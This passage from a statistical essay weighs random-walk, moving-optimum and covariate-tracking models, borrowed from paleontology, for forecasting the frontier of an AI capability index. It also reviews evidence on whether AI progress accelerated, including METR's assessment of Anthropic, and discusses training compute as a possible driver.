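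This is the opposite of the positive correlation that Farmer and Lafond found. One likely reason is that their yearly figures are often averages, and averaging by itself makes neighbouring changes more alike, whereas AI scores have errors almost as large as a typical step. The success of random walks in forecasting costs is therefore weak evidence that random walks suit the ECI.

### How much random change could still be hidden?

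Random change may be present even though its estimated variance is zero. The table below shows how well a random walk with a trend, plus the reported errors, fits the data at different step variances. The calculation treats GPT-5's score as exact and the other errors as independent. The last column compares each variance's likelihood with that of the best-fitting variance, zero.

| Step variance, squared points per year | Trend rate | Standard error | Relative likelihood |
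|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 1.1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 3.6 | 0.03 |

The likelihood falls slowly as the step variance rises from zero. The data are about a quarter as probable with a step variance of 5 as with zero, which is too small a difference to rule out 5. But a step variance of 5 almost triples the standard error of the trend rate. By the usual likelihood criterion, a 95% interval for the step variance runs from zero to about 8 or 9. Setting it to zero and reporting a trend rate of 13.2 ± 0.7 would therefore claim far more certainty than the data support.

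Other technologies suggest how erratic AI progress might be. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve more erratically. The standard deviation of yearly changes was about half the average yearly change for transistors, slightly more than half for hard drives, and one and a half times the average for solar panels. If AI progress were as erratic as that of transistors, relative to its average pace, its step variance would be close to 50.

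The table makes such a value look very unlikely. AI progress may have been unusually steady in these 21 months. But the calculation assumes independent errors and does not account for how the releases entered the series, and both simplifications make progress look steadier than it was.

### Shared errors and missing falls

Errors shared by neighbouring scores cancel when one score is subtracted from the next, so more of the observed difference can be real change. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.6, the mean squared difference expected from error alone drops from 3.7 to 1.8. The observed value is 2.4, and the excess corresponds to a step variance of about 4 per year. Any correlation above roughly 0.4 would make the estimated step variance positive instead of zero.

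Correlations of this size are plausible. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used to analyse GPT-4's lead, the intervals are roughly twice as wide, and even GPT-5 has one, from 147.3 to 156.3. If those errors were independent, the mean squared deviation from the expected gain should be about 16 for steps between 11 of the record releases. It is actually 2.5, so most of the error in that edition must shift neighbouring scores in the same direction.

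The September intervals probably leave out much of this shared error because they fix both anchors. Measuring how much remains would require the 500 resampled versions of the index. Costa found a similar dependence in the wider record of AI progress, where repeated observations rely heavily on a few sources.

Selecting only records adds a bias in the same direction, because it leaves out falls. The observed scatter is therefore small partly because of how Epoch AI chose the 13 releases.

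Even the list of models in the series is uncertain. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had placed Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but the edition used for the GPT-4 analysis puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead. If Claude Fable 5 hadn't counted as a record in September, the series would have ended in April, and the random-walk estimate of the trend rate would be 15.6 instead of 14.9.

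There is still evidence of a trend despite all of this. Because records can only rise, score errors would create some apparent progress even if the frontier stood still, but errors of one or two points can't produce a gain of 26. Ignoring score errors, the data are about 350 times as probable under a random walk with a trend as under one without, and AICc favors the trend once that factor exceeds 5.7.

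### What would a moving-optimum fit add?

The moving-optimum model with a trend has at least five parameters: the starting value, the trend rate, the pull strength and the two step variances. The 13 scores provide information about the first two but can't separate the other three from one another.

When the pull toward the optimum is strong, the trait's own random changes are indistinguishable from independent score errors. The reported errors already explain the scatter, so the best estimate of the stationary variance is zero. Random movement of the optimum would cause lasting deviations, and the best estimate of its variance is also zero. With both step variances at zero, the pull strength could affect only the shape of the early part of the series, before the lag settles.

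The start of the frontier provides little evidence about the half-life. If the frontier had started at its optimum, it should have risen slowly at first, but the step from o1-mini to o1 was the largest of all. A fast start would make sense if the frontier had begun far below its optimum, which would then have pulled it up strongly. However, this step exceeds the expected gain by only 2.1 points, with a standard error of 1.8 from errors in the scores, so it can't determine the half-life on its own.

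The model is certain to have a worse AICc than a straight line here. With 13 scores, a five-parameter model must make the data about 800 times as probable as a two-parameter straight line with known score errors does to match the line's AICc. If the reported errors are right and independent, even a curve that passed exactly through every score would make the data less than 200 times as probable as the line does, so no combination of pull strength and step variances can make up for the penalty on the extra parameters. The same applies to Voje's standard version without a trend if it estimates a separate starting optimum, because it then also has five parameters.

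Software would still produce estimates. The help page for Voje's function, *Fit an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model with an optimum that evolves*, includes an example with 60 samples from a simulated random walk, which has no pull toward an optimum. The estimated pull strength is 0.089, equivalent to a half-life of about eight sampling intervals, and the estimated step variance of the optimum is practically zero. Someone who didn't know the series was a random walk might interpret these results as slow adaptation to a fixed optimum.

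Knowing the size of the errors doesn't fully solve the problem either. *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, a simulation study from ecology, found that estimates were often far from the true values when measurement error was much larger than random change in the hidden process. Setting the measurement error to its true value helped, but severe problems remained, especially when that error was large.

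The model could improve the treatment of the latest deviation by letting it fade at an estimated rate instead of vanishing at once or lasting forever. But Claude Fable 5 lies only 0.5 points above the regression line. Whether that gap lasts or fades changes the forecast by the equivalent of two weeks of progress, far less than the uncertainty from any other source.

Richer models have also improved forecasts only modestly for other technologies. When Farmer and Lafond used the correlation between neighbouring changes to improve the forecasts themselves, the errors shrank by a few percent. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts based on experience, usually measured by cumulative production, were slightly better than forecasts based on time.

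Farmer and Lafond could also pool data from 53 technologies, whereas there is only one AI frontier. Their individual series often had only 15 or 20 points, too few to estimate the correlation for each technology, so they assumed a single value for all of them and estimated it from thousands of forecast errors. Series for different AI companies or benchmarks could provide more data, but they share many of the same causes and errors, so they would provide less information than the same number of unrelated technologies.

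### A simulation that would settle it

A simulation could show how all these problems combine in such a short series, which formulas can't do. It would apply each method to artificial frontiers whose true trend rate is known. Farmer and Lafond tested their own forecasts this way. They generated artificial copies of their cost data, with the same number of years for each technology, and repeated the whole forecasting procedure on each copy.

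For the 13 releases, the simulation would need these steps:

1. Choose the true values. The trend rate could be 14 points a year, with step variances of the optimum of 0, 5, 20 and 50 and half-lives of 10 days, 63 days and one year. The trait's own step variance should give stationary standard deviations of 0 and 1 point.
2. Generate the optimum and the frontier at the 13 real dates, using the exact equations for uneven gaps. Some runs should start at the optimum and others with the lag already settled.
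3. Add score errors of the reported size, first independent, then with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbours. A third version should use the correlations in Epoch AI's 500 resampled indices.
4. Select the records. Instead of a single model, place five contenders at each date, some of them below the frontier, and keep the highest score only if it beats the previous record. Some series will then have fewer than 13 releases. Repeat every setting without this selection, to show how much damage it does.
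5. Fit a straight line, a random walk with a trend, the same random walk with score errors, and a moving-optimum model with a trend. Start each search from several points.
6. Report the coverage, which is the share of runs in which the 90% interval for the trend rate contains the true value. Do the same for forecasts one year ahead.

With 1,000 runs per setting, the standard error of the coverage would be about one percentage point. The results should also include the average width of the intervals, because a method can achieve good coverage just by producing wide intervals. For the other parameters, the most useful figures are how often the step variances are estimated as zero and how often the estimated pull strength reaches the limit of the search.

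A moving-optimum model would be worth using if its 90% intervals contained the true trend rate in about 90% of runs and were narrower than those of the random walk with score errors. If it failed this test with 13 releases, longer artificial series with the same average gap between releases would show how many it needs. At the present pace of about seven records a year, the real series would reach 26 releases in spring 2028.

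## Can they tell lasting acceleration from a jump or a lucky run?

The estimates so far are based on a constant trend rate, but much of the current debate is about whether the rate has risen. A single high score isn't enough to show that it has. The trend may have become steeper, capability may have jumped once and then continued at the old rate, the frontier may have run ahead temporarily, or the score may be too high. Distinguishing these explanations requires scores from later releases.

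### What should the next releases show?

Suppose that the trend is 14 points a year, the pull strength is 4 per year, and a new model scores 5 points above the expected path. The moving-optimum model with a trend gives a different forecast in each case:

| Explanation | What happened in the model | Expected lead over the old path after 2 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
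| Steeper trend | The trend rate doubled to 28 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 18.7 |
| One-off jump | The optimum rose by 5 points and the frontier caught up | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Temporary excursion | A random change lifted the frontier above its usual distance from the optimum | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Measurement error | Nothing changed except the reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The frontier lags behind its optimum, so the doubled trend would have had to begin about seven months before the high score. The same lag means that a steeper trend becomes visible only some time after it begins.

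The standard model has no separate term for a jump, so it can only represent one as a large random movement of the optimum, which also lasts. But these movements are normally distributed in the model, and with a step variance of 5 per year, a 5-point movement within an average gap of 53 days would be almost six standard deviations. Fitting the model to such a jump would raise the estimated step variance. In a plain random walk with a trend, one such step among 12 adds about 16 squared points per year to the estimate, so a single jump makes the whole history look erratic.

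A jump or a lucky run is harder to recognise in a series of record releases, because the series can't fall. If a score is 5 points too high, the true frontier takes about 130 days to reach it at the normal rate, so the error looks like a burst of progress followed by a pause.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using its capability scale to detect rapid accelerations. Larger accelerations could be detected sooner. The estimates below assume that readings scatter independently by 1.5 points, that lasting random change has a step variance of 5 per year, and that we know the old trend exactly. Four releases spread over the five months after the change would give the new slope a standard error of about 6 points a year, just enough to distinguish a doubling of the trend from 14 to 28 points a year from a jump followed by the old trend. Detecting an increase to 1.4 times the old rate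 would take about eight releases, or a year.

### Mode shifts and "accelerated evolution" in evoTS

Voje's package evoTS can also split a series in two and fit a different model to each part. These mode-shift models can represent a steeper trend as two random walks with different trend rates, and a jump as two periods of stasis or two fixed optima, as in the radiolarian series. Neither model of a jump suits a frontier that was rising before the jump and keeps rising afterwards. Fitting two trends instead puts the jump in a single step, which inflates the step variance. A temporary excursion needs no shift, and measurement error belongs in the sampling variance.

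AICc heavily penalizes splitting a short series. If each part has its own trend rate and step variance, the model has six parameters, including the starting value and the date of the shift. To match the AICc of a random walk with one trend, the split model must make the data about 5,800 times as probable as the random walk does when there are 13 readings, and about 106 times as probable when there are 26.

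The package also has a model called "accelerated evolution", whose name could mislead an AI forecaster. The model is a random walk whose step variance grows exponentially over time. It has no trend rate, so its best forecast is always the current value, and only the uncertainty grows faster. A lineage that fluctuates more and more over time fits this model, whether it ends up higher or lower.

When the model is fitted to a steadily rising series, the apparent step variance shrinks as releases become more frequent, so steady progress can look like slowing evolution. This would happen in the September data, where the first six gaps between record releases average 65 days and the last six average 41.

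### Did reasoning models change the trend?

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested for acceleration by forecasting instead of judging how well curves fit past data. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from answers to individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML

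For each, it compared eight curves. One was a single straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third allowed one break if the data supported it. The other five bent upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways to check that the result didn't depend on which releases it counted. One version used only record releases, and another used the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the frontier a value for every day, either by carrying the last record forward or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight lines keep frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

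Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors within six months of the cutoff. Afterwards, it checked whether dropping one observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve did best.

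Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models worked best overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, which suggests both a jump and a steeper trend. Several upward-bending curves also forecast well on individual measures, which is why Epoch AI didn't commit to a precise growth rate.

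WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But only about a year of the WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train models on the results. The acceleration may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

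The study is good evidence against a single straight line. But with all eight curves, the analysis assumes that deviations are temporary, so a series of lasting random gains could make a steeper line seem better supported than it is. Someone forecasting in early 2024 also couldn't have known that reasoning models would need a separate line.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI looked for a break without using these labels. It fitted two connected lines to 17 record scores from December 2021 to December 2025 and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the increase and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

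By AIC, a fit with two lines had 13.5 times as much support as a fit with one. With the correction for small samples, which Epoch AI didn't apply, the ratio falls to about 4.

The two fitted lines had to meet, so if capability jumped and then rose faster, they could fit the jump only by bending too early. Reasoning models could therefore still be the cause, even though the interval for the date of the bend ends before OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024.

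The lines that Epoch AI fitted later, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, show the size of this effect. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning model was released, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. The two lines, if extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before that release. So an early break date is compatible with a later jump.

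### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index, often called the AECI. The AECI covers about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores shouldn't be read on the public index's scale. They can still show whether Anthropic's models depart from their own past trend.

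Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, clearly did. In its system card, Anthropic estimated the acceleration with the break at two different models:

| Last model before the break | Earlier slope, points per year | Later slope, points per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Two months separate Claude Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. At 4.28 times the earlier pace, those two months would contain more than eight months of progress at the old rate. But the later slope is estimated from very few models over a very short interval, which inflates rates. Moving the break one model earlier cuts the ratio by more than half.

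Anthropic gave a more useful figure in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. It fitted a line to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. If Claude Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher two months later, a gain that would take about seven months at the line's slope.

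Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars. If all of Anthropic's models had already been improving much faster, it should have been higher. The result fits a one-off gain from building a larger model, and Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use. A larger model can bring progress forward, but a company can't keep increasing model size this much every few months.

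However, these two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a jump from the start of a steeper trend. Opus 4.7 belongs to a class of smaller models, and nine days was too short for Mythos Preview to have helped much with its development. Anthropic may also have used Mythos Preview to train Opus 4.7, which would have raised the smaller model's score above its own trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

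Unreleased models provide the later readings needed to answer this question. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

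METR judged more broadly that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change, but argues that the internal models rule this out because they kept improving faster after the step. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well. In that case, part of the measured acceleration is a one-time gain.

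The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

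As a rough check for acceleration, we can fit the 13 record releases on the public ECI with a line that may bend on 7 October 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. The slope rises from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year, a ratio of 1.4. The increase of 4.5 points a year has a standard error of 2.2, and by AICc the bent line and a straight one are equally good. GPT-5 Pro is also the model furthest below the straight line, which makes the change in slope there look especially large. The scores are compatible with the smaller of METR's two ratios, but also with no acceleration.

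The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed version of the gain OpenAI got from training reasoning models at scale, rather than the result of AI speeding up research.

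Epoch AI's September data support half of this account. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose at 12.9 points a year. From there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at 22.4. Whether OpenAI sped up again in the same period depends on one choice of endpoint:

| Model used to divide OpenAI's record releases | Rate from o1-mini to that model | Rate from that model to GPT-5.5 Pro |
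|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 21.0 |

The choice between two models only 0.3 points apart decides whether OpenAI's progress looks nearly steady or sharply faster.

A total can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this effect in the revenue of AI companies. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger share of the total, combined growth rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in 2026. The frontier can also accelerate this way when a faster-improving company takes the lead. A single moving-optimum series would show a steeper trend, but not that only the leader had changed.

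Finding an acceleration also doesn't reveal its cause. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but called this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

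### Did the November record beat the forecast?

Epoch AI's line ends with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it can be tested against later models. For 19 November, Epoch AI forecast a record of 168.3, with a 90% interval of 164.7 to 174.4. The random walk with a trend gives 169.1 for the same day, with an interval of 163.0 to 175.3.

GPT-6 Astra comfortably passed an earlier test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 166. Epoch AI's line rises from 165.0 in late August to 166.4 on 1 October, so the score was close to the forecast whenever the model came out in those weeks. But the model scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a gap equal to about five months of progress on the general trend, so the mix of benchmarks could have put its overall score above or below the line.

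The record of 174 that Epoch AI announced in November belongs to Claude Fable 5.2. That score is sometimes attributed to GPT-6.2 Astra, but Hong (2026) says only that the two models lead the index, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra uses OpenAI's own variant of the index. Scores from that variant don't belong in the public series.

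Taken at face value, the score of 174 is 5.7 points above the line, or almost five months ahead of it. The score is just inside Epoch AI's interval, and its lead is close to the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's earlier trend.

However, the change to the Bayesian method may account for part of the lead, and scores had changed even under the old method. GPT-5.5 Pro first scored 159, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*, but 161.7 in the September data. The first score is about 1 point below the September line, and the second is 1.6 points above it.

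The Intelligence Index, which combines another set of benchmarks, also shows a substantial gain in the autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more on it than GPT-6 Astra and came second only to Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The new ECI method is therefore unlikely to have created the whole increase, but the two scales have different units, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 5.7-point lead is real.

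Finding out requires refitting Epoch AI's line to older scores recalculated with the new method. If the entire lead survived, the releases of the following six months would help distinguish a one-off jump from lasting acceleration. By 19 May 2027, the old line would reach 175. The frontier would be at about 181 if a one-off jump were followed by the old trend, and at about 188 if the pace had doubled in November.

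## Does tying the optimum to a measured driver help?

In the models so far, nobody has measured the optimum, so researchers have to infer its movement from the trait. If they have a record of what moves it, such as past temperatures, they can use that record instead:

θ(t) = b₀ + b₁x(t)

Here *x*(*t*) is the recorded driver, *b*₁ is how far the optimum moves when the driver rises by one unit, and *b*₀ is the optimum when the driver is zero. As before, the trait follows the optimum with pull strength α and also changes at random. Paleontologists call this a covariate-tracking model. It has only one more parameter than the fixed-optimum model, and the paleoTS package can fit it. The software holds the optimum constant between samples, which is reasonable if the driver changes little over that interval.

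### Diatoms and summer sunlight

Hunt and colleagues developed the model for *Stephanodiscus yellowstonensis*, a diatom that lives only in Yellowstone Lake. The series has 63 samples, most with 50 individuals, and covers about 14,000 years. The trait is the logarithm of the number of spines, which rose quickly between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and then declined slowly and unevenly.

They tried two drivers. June sunlight at the lake's latitude peaked around 11,000 years ago and has fallen since, while the share of pine pollen in the sediment reflects changes in vegetation. These are the results for the main candidates:

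| Model | Parameters | AICc units behind the best | Akaike weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum follows sunlight, step variance drops 10,000 years ago | 6 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Optimum follows sunlight | 5 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| Random walk, step variance drops 10,000 years ago | 3 | 5.9 | 0.03 |
| Random walk | 2 | 6.6 | 0.02 |
| Optimum follows pine pollen | 5 | 6.7 | 0.02 |
| Fixed optimum | 4 | 8.0 | 0.01 |
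| Random walk with a trend | 3 | 8.3 | 0.01 |

Letting the optimum follow sunlight adds one parameter to the fixed-optimum model, improves its AICc by 6.1 units and makes the data about 70 times as probable. In the best model, an extra 10 watts of sunlight per square metre raises the optimal number of spines by about 8% (95% interval 3 to 15%).

The drop in step variance has weaker support. Hunt and colleagues dated it from evidence that the environment became more stable at that time, but they added it only after checking the prediction errors of simpler models. The estimated variance falls to about a third of its earlier value. The published interval for the later variance doesn't contain the estimate, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

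The estimated half-life is about 280 years, with an interval from 90 to 2,800 years. This estimate is close to the median gap of 258 years between samples. Hunt and colleagues warn that the pull could be much stronger than estimated, because only more closely spaced samples would reveal a faster response. An ordinary regression of spine number on sunlight gives almost the same line as the full model, as expected if the diatom adapts quickly. The sunlight record therefore helps to locate the optimum but provides little information about how fast the diatom follows it.

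Sunlight is also unlikely to be the only driver. If chance alone caused the remaining random changes, the effective population would have been only about 500 to 10,000 cells, which Hunt and colleagues consider unrealistically low. They suspect other factors also moved the optimum. Since sunlight rose and fell only once in the series, any other factor that peaked at about the same time could fit the data nearly as well.

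### Bryozoans and ocean temperature

Ergon (2025), in *Adaptive Peak Tracking as Explanation of Sparse Fossil Data*, used a simpler method on far fewer samples. The trait is the size of the feeding units in *Microporella agonistes*, a bryozoan (a tiny animal that lives in colonies) from New Zealand. The nine samples are spread over the last 2.3 million years. The driver is the ratio of oxygen isotopes in deep-sea sediment, which is higher when the water is colder.

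Ergon assumes that the trait always stays close to its optimum, so the method estimates no pull strength. It has four steps:

1. Smooth the isotope record with a moving average, because it fluctuates strongly and the fossil dates are uncertain.
2. Read off the smoothed value at the date of each fossil sample.
3. Fit a straight line of trait against isotope value, giving more weight to the more precise samples.
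4. Apply that line to the whole isotope record to predict the trait at dates without fossils.

The slope was 0.52 ± 0.10 log units per isotope unit. When Ergon left out each sample in turn and predicted it from the others, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0020.

However, the result depends on the smoothing. Using the average isotope value over the period each sample covers lowers the slope to 0.19 and makes the mean squared error more than five times as large. Ergon also excluded two recent samples with extreme isotope values. The fitted line predicts much smaller feeding units for these samples than the real ones, so the relationship failed where the driver had moved furthest.

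Ergon's follow-up, *Examples of Adaptive Peak Tracking as Found in the Fossil Record* (2025), reported errors in the first paper's model comparison, recalculated it and added three more series. As a further check, the last column below counts the width of the smoothing window as a parameter. Ergon chose the width that gave the best score, but counted it as a parameter only for the sticklebacks.

| Trait series | Samples | AICc, tracking | AICc, straight line in time | AICc, tracking with window counted |
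|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryozoan feeding units | 9 | −23 | −18 | −16 |
| Bryozoan brood chambers | 7 | −9 | −8 | +5 |
| Ostracod (a small crustacean) body size | 10 | −51 | −43 | −45 |
| Stickleback fin rays | 26 | −131 | −121 | −131 |

A straight line in time therefore scores better than tracking for both bryozoan traits once the window is counted. Tracking scored 5 to 28 units better than a random walk with a trend in all four series, but that comparison is less exact because the random walk's score is calculated from changes between samples.

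The penalty also does not account for the choice of driver. For the ostracod, temperatures estimated from magnesium and calcium did no better than a straight line, so Ergon used the isotope record. For the sticklebacks, Ergon also adjusted the uncertain starting date to improve the fit. Two dates 40,000 years apart both worked well, probably because the smoothed record has a cycle of about 41,000 years, so shifting it by one cycle lines up the peaks again.

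### Why shared trends mislead

Hunt and colleagues warn that a covariate-tracking model can get spuriously strong support when the trait and the driver both have a trend. If the driver rises steadily, with *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *gt*, the optimum is

θ(t) = (b₀ + b₁x₀) + b₁g t

This is a straight line with trend rate *m* = *b*₁*g*. Any other steadily rising driver would give the same line with a different *b*₁, whether or not it is related to the trait.

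One safeguard is to include a plain trend among the competing models. The trend has fewer parameters, so a model with a driver scores better only if the driver's ups and downs match those of the trait. In the Yellowstone series, the random walk with a trend is 6.5 AICc units worse than the simpler sunlight model.

Another option is to relate changes in the trait to changes in the driver. Hunt and colleagues suggest this for samples so far apart that the trait has caught up with its optimum in between. With a trend term added, the change over a gap *D* is

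Δy = mD + b₁Δx + noise

If the driver rises steadily, Δ*x* equals *gD*, and the data can determine only the sum *m* + *b*₁*g*. Unequal gaps don't help, because both terms grow in proportion to the gap. The data can separate *m* from *b*₁ only if the driver's rate of increase varies.

### Training compute as a driver

For AI, the obvious candidate driver is the logarithm of training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model). *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* tested forecasts based on compute as well as on release date, but its published forecasts start from release date.

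If compute grows by a constant factor each year, its logarithm rises linearly with time, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of time. The ECI scores of the 13 record releases have a correlation of 0.99 with release date. Any quantity that rose steadily over the 21 months they span would correlate with the scores just as strongly.

The compute figures are also unreliable. In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this total includes reinforcement learning.

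If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, the error would change only *b*₀, but an overestimate that grew over time would create a false trend. Even if real compute had stayed level, steadily rising estimates would still fit the ECI almost perfectly.

Kaplan has access to figures that outsiders lack, so the statement is strong evidence about Anthropic. But it gives an upper limit for "most" models rather than a data series, and only one of the 13 record releases, Claude Fable 5, came from Anthropic. A reply to backslashN notes that the largest models, including Fable, may have exceeded the limit.

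Figures from Kaplan's article, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show gains that pretraining loss does not capture. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. Extra compute may still explain part of these gains, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

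### Could algorithmic progress be a second driver?

The model could include algorithmic progress as a second driver, but nobody measures it directly. Researchers usually estimate it from how much less compute a newer AI model needs to reach the same capability, so using that estimate to explain capability would be circular.

The estimates also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year.

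Model size could explain part of the difference. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In an invented example, the same technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a very large one. More compute then also makes the algorithms look better, so a model that simply adds the effects of compute and algorithms would be wrong.

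Compute for experiments may matter as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it reduces the share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI assistance from METR's 80% to less than half. The argument uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling experiment compute makes progress 1.37 times as fast. This driver changes the trend rate, not the position of the optimum, so it would need a different equation:

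dθ/dt = b₀ + b₁x(t)

In this version, steady growth in the driver produces acceleration.

### What would a useful driver look like?

A useful driver would stand still at times and jump at others, on dates that researchers know. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute raises the optimum by 12 ECI points, and that compute stays level for a while and then quadruples. The optimum jumps by 7.2 points, and the frontier follows at a speed that depends on the pull strength. With releases every 53 days, the gains since the jump would be:

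| Pull strength, per year | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

We can't distinguish the two pull strengths using a steadily rising driver, because once the lag settles, it only shifts the line. A single jump would barely distinguish them with independent score errors of 1.3 points, even if we knew exactly how far the optimum had moved. The driver would have to jump several times, preferably with some falls or pauses, so that the result didn't depend on a chance match with one burst of progress.

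The jumps also have to be larger than the errors in the record. Suppose that compute is typically 26% above or below its trend and that the frontier responds immediately. With exact compute figures, 13 releases would give an estimate of about 12 ± 3.6 points per tenfold increase, which is clearly different from zero. If the compute figures were typically wrong by a factor of two, the estimate would shrink to about 1.2 ± 1.5, which can't be distinguished from zero.

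The reported score errors already account for the scatter around the trend line in the current series, so little is left for any driver to explain.

Pretraining loss is a more promising record than estimated compute, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now published their own curves. However, the index score can change without the loss changing. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell from about 0.904 to 0.876 and the score rose by 10 points, whereas from GPT-4o to o1 only the score changed. A moving-optimum model would therefore need a second driver for reinforcement learning. It would also have to treat each company separately because, as oaoage notes, companies measure loss with their own code and the values aren't directly comparable.

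Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on how companies divide their compute, and gives a first snapshot. Dated reports from several companies could show how capability responds when that division changes, which a single snapshot can't.

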